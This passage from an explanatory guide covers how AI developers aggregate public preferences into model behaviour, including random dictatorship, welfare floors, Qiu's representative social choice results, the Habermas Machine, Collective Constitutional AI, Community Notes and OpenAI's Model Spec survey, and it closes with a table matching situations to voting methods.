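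Random dictatorship gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences, and a single model can reproduce its average effects on everyone exactly or as closely as we like. But random dictatorship can greatly harm a minority. If 99 of 100 people slightly prefer a response that would be disastrous for the other person, the model gives that response 99% of the time. Still, the loss of total welfare was limited in data on chatbot responses, kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems.

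To set floors, a developer needs an estimate of each person's preferences and a good idea of what choices the model will face. The guarantee covers only the features in the estimate. If users who are supposedly above the floor report that the model has made things worse for them, the estimate may have left out something they care about.

### Small samples of people and questions

Developers can ask only some people about some questions, but must apply the results to everyone and every question. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) studies rules that work from such samples.

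If every question has two possible answers, the rule can choose the permitted behaviour that agrees with the most sampled answers. This is like the court choosing the nearest consistent set of judgments, and it also lets answers to one question affect the behaviour chosen for another. With a large enough sample, the choice does nearly as well for the whole population as the best permitted behaviour. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many answers, and more flexible models need larger samples.

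With three or more possible answers per question, a version of Arrow's theorem returns. Suppose the rule must be able to rank the answers to each question in any order. Qiu proved that no rule can then meet three conditions with a probability that approaches certainty as the sample grows:

- It respects unanimous preferences.
- It compares two answers using only people's preferences between those two.
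- It settles on an order for any two answers unless the population is evenly split.

The theorem doesn't need to mention dictators, because these rules ignore who gave each answer.

Links between questions can remove the conflict. In one of Qiu's examples, a jury recommends acquittal, community service or prison for each of two burglars, one of whom stole $5,000 and the other $50,000. If the jury must not treat the smaller theft more harshly than the larger one, it can always make its recommendation for the smaller theft more lenient, but it can't always make it harsher. The impossibility arises if, for some question, the changes of answer that are always allowed form a circle of at least three answers. Here those changes run in only one direction, so they can't form a circle.

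An AI company could similarly require a model never to be stricter about a mild request than about a dangerous one. This rule can prevent some conflicts between the conditions, but it also stops the public from choosing some combinations of answers.

### What developers have tried

In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers presented the Habermas Machine, whose data Nasipuri and colleagues used. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predictions using the Schulze method, a voting rule related to Split Cycle and Ranked Pairs. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the machine revises it. More than 5,700 people took part in the research, and participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per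 cent of the time. Because the machine both drafts the options and predicts the votes, it is important that members can reject the result.

In 2023, for Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for training a chatbot and vote on one another's. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers favoured statements with support across different opinion groups, and trained a model on the result. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. Voting on each principle separately avoids having to rank them all, but popular principles can still conflict, and someone then has to decide which takes priority.

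Community Notes, a real-world example in Stanford's *Aggregation*, also relies on agreement across groups. Users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts, and the system favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. Identifying who usually disagrees requires many ratings from the same people.

OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four responses to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants' rankings matched the model's about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

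The average of 80 per cent doesn't show whether the same people disagreed every time. OpenAI also didn't use a fixed voting rule to turn the rankings into policy. Researchers and a reasoning model proposed changes, and an internal review adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. This let the company consider risks that individual rankings don't show, such as large-scale political manipulation, but left it with the final decision. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

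By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company was still investing in public feedback of this kind.

### Matching the route to the decision

| Situation | Suitable route | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The answer affects only the user, as with tone or length | Personalise it | Users see only views they already hold |
| A default has a natural scale, such as answer length | Take the median of people's favourite settings | Many people prefer both extremes to the middle |
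| People must answer several linked yes-or-no questions | Choose the permitted set of answers that agrees with the most votes | Small changes to the list of questions change the result |
| People must choose once among a few written policies | Close the list, then use Split Cycle or the Borda count | Deleting a losing policy changes the winner |
| People disagree, the stakes are low and the question comes up often | Use Nash learning, or a proportional lottery to protect minorities | Near-copies change the probabilities, or the same people always lose |
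| Some people could suffer serious harm | Ask how strongly people feel and set a floor on welfare | People report harm that the estimates missed |
| A small group needs a joint statement | Draft several statements, let members rank them, then revise | Members reject the winning statement |
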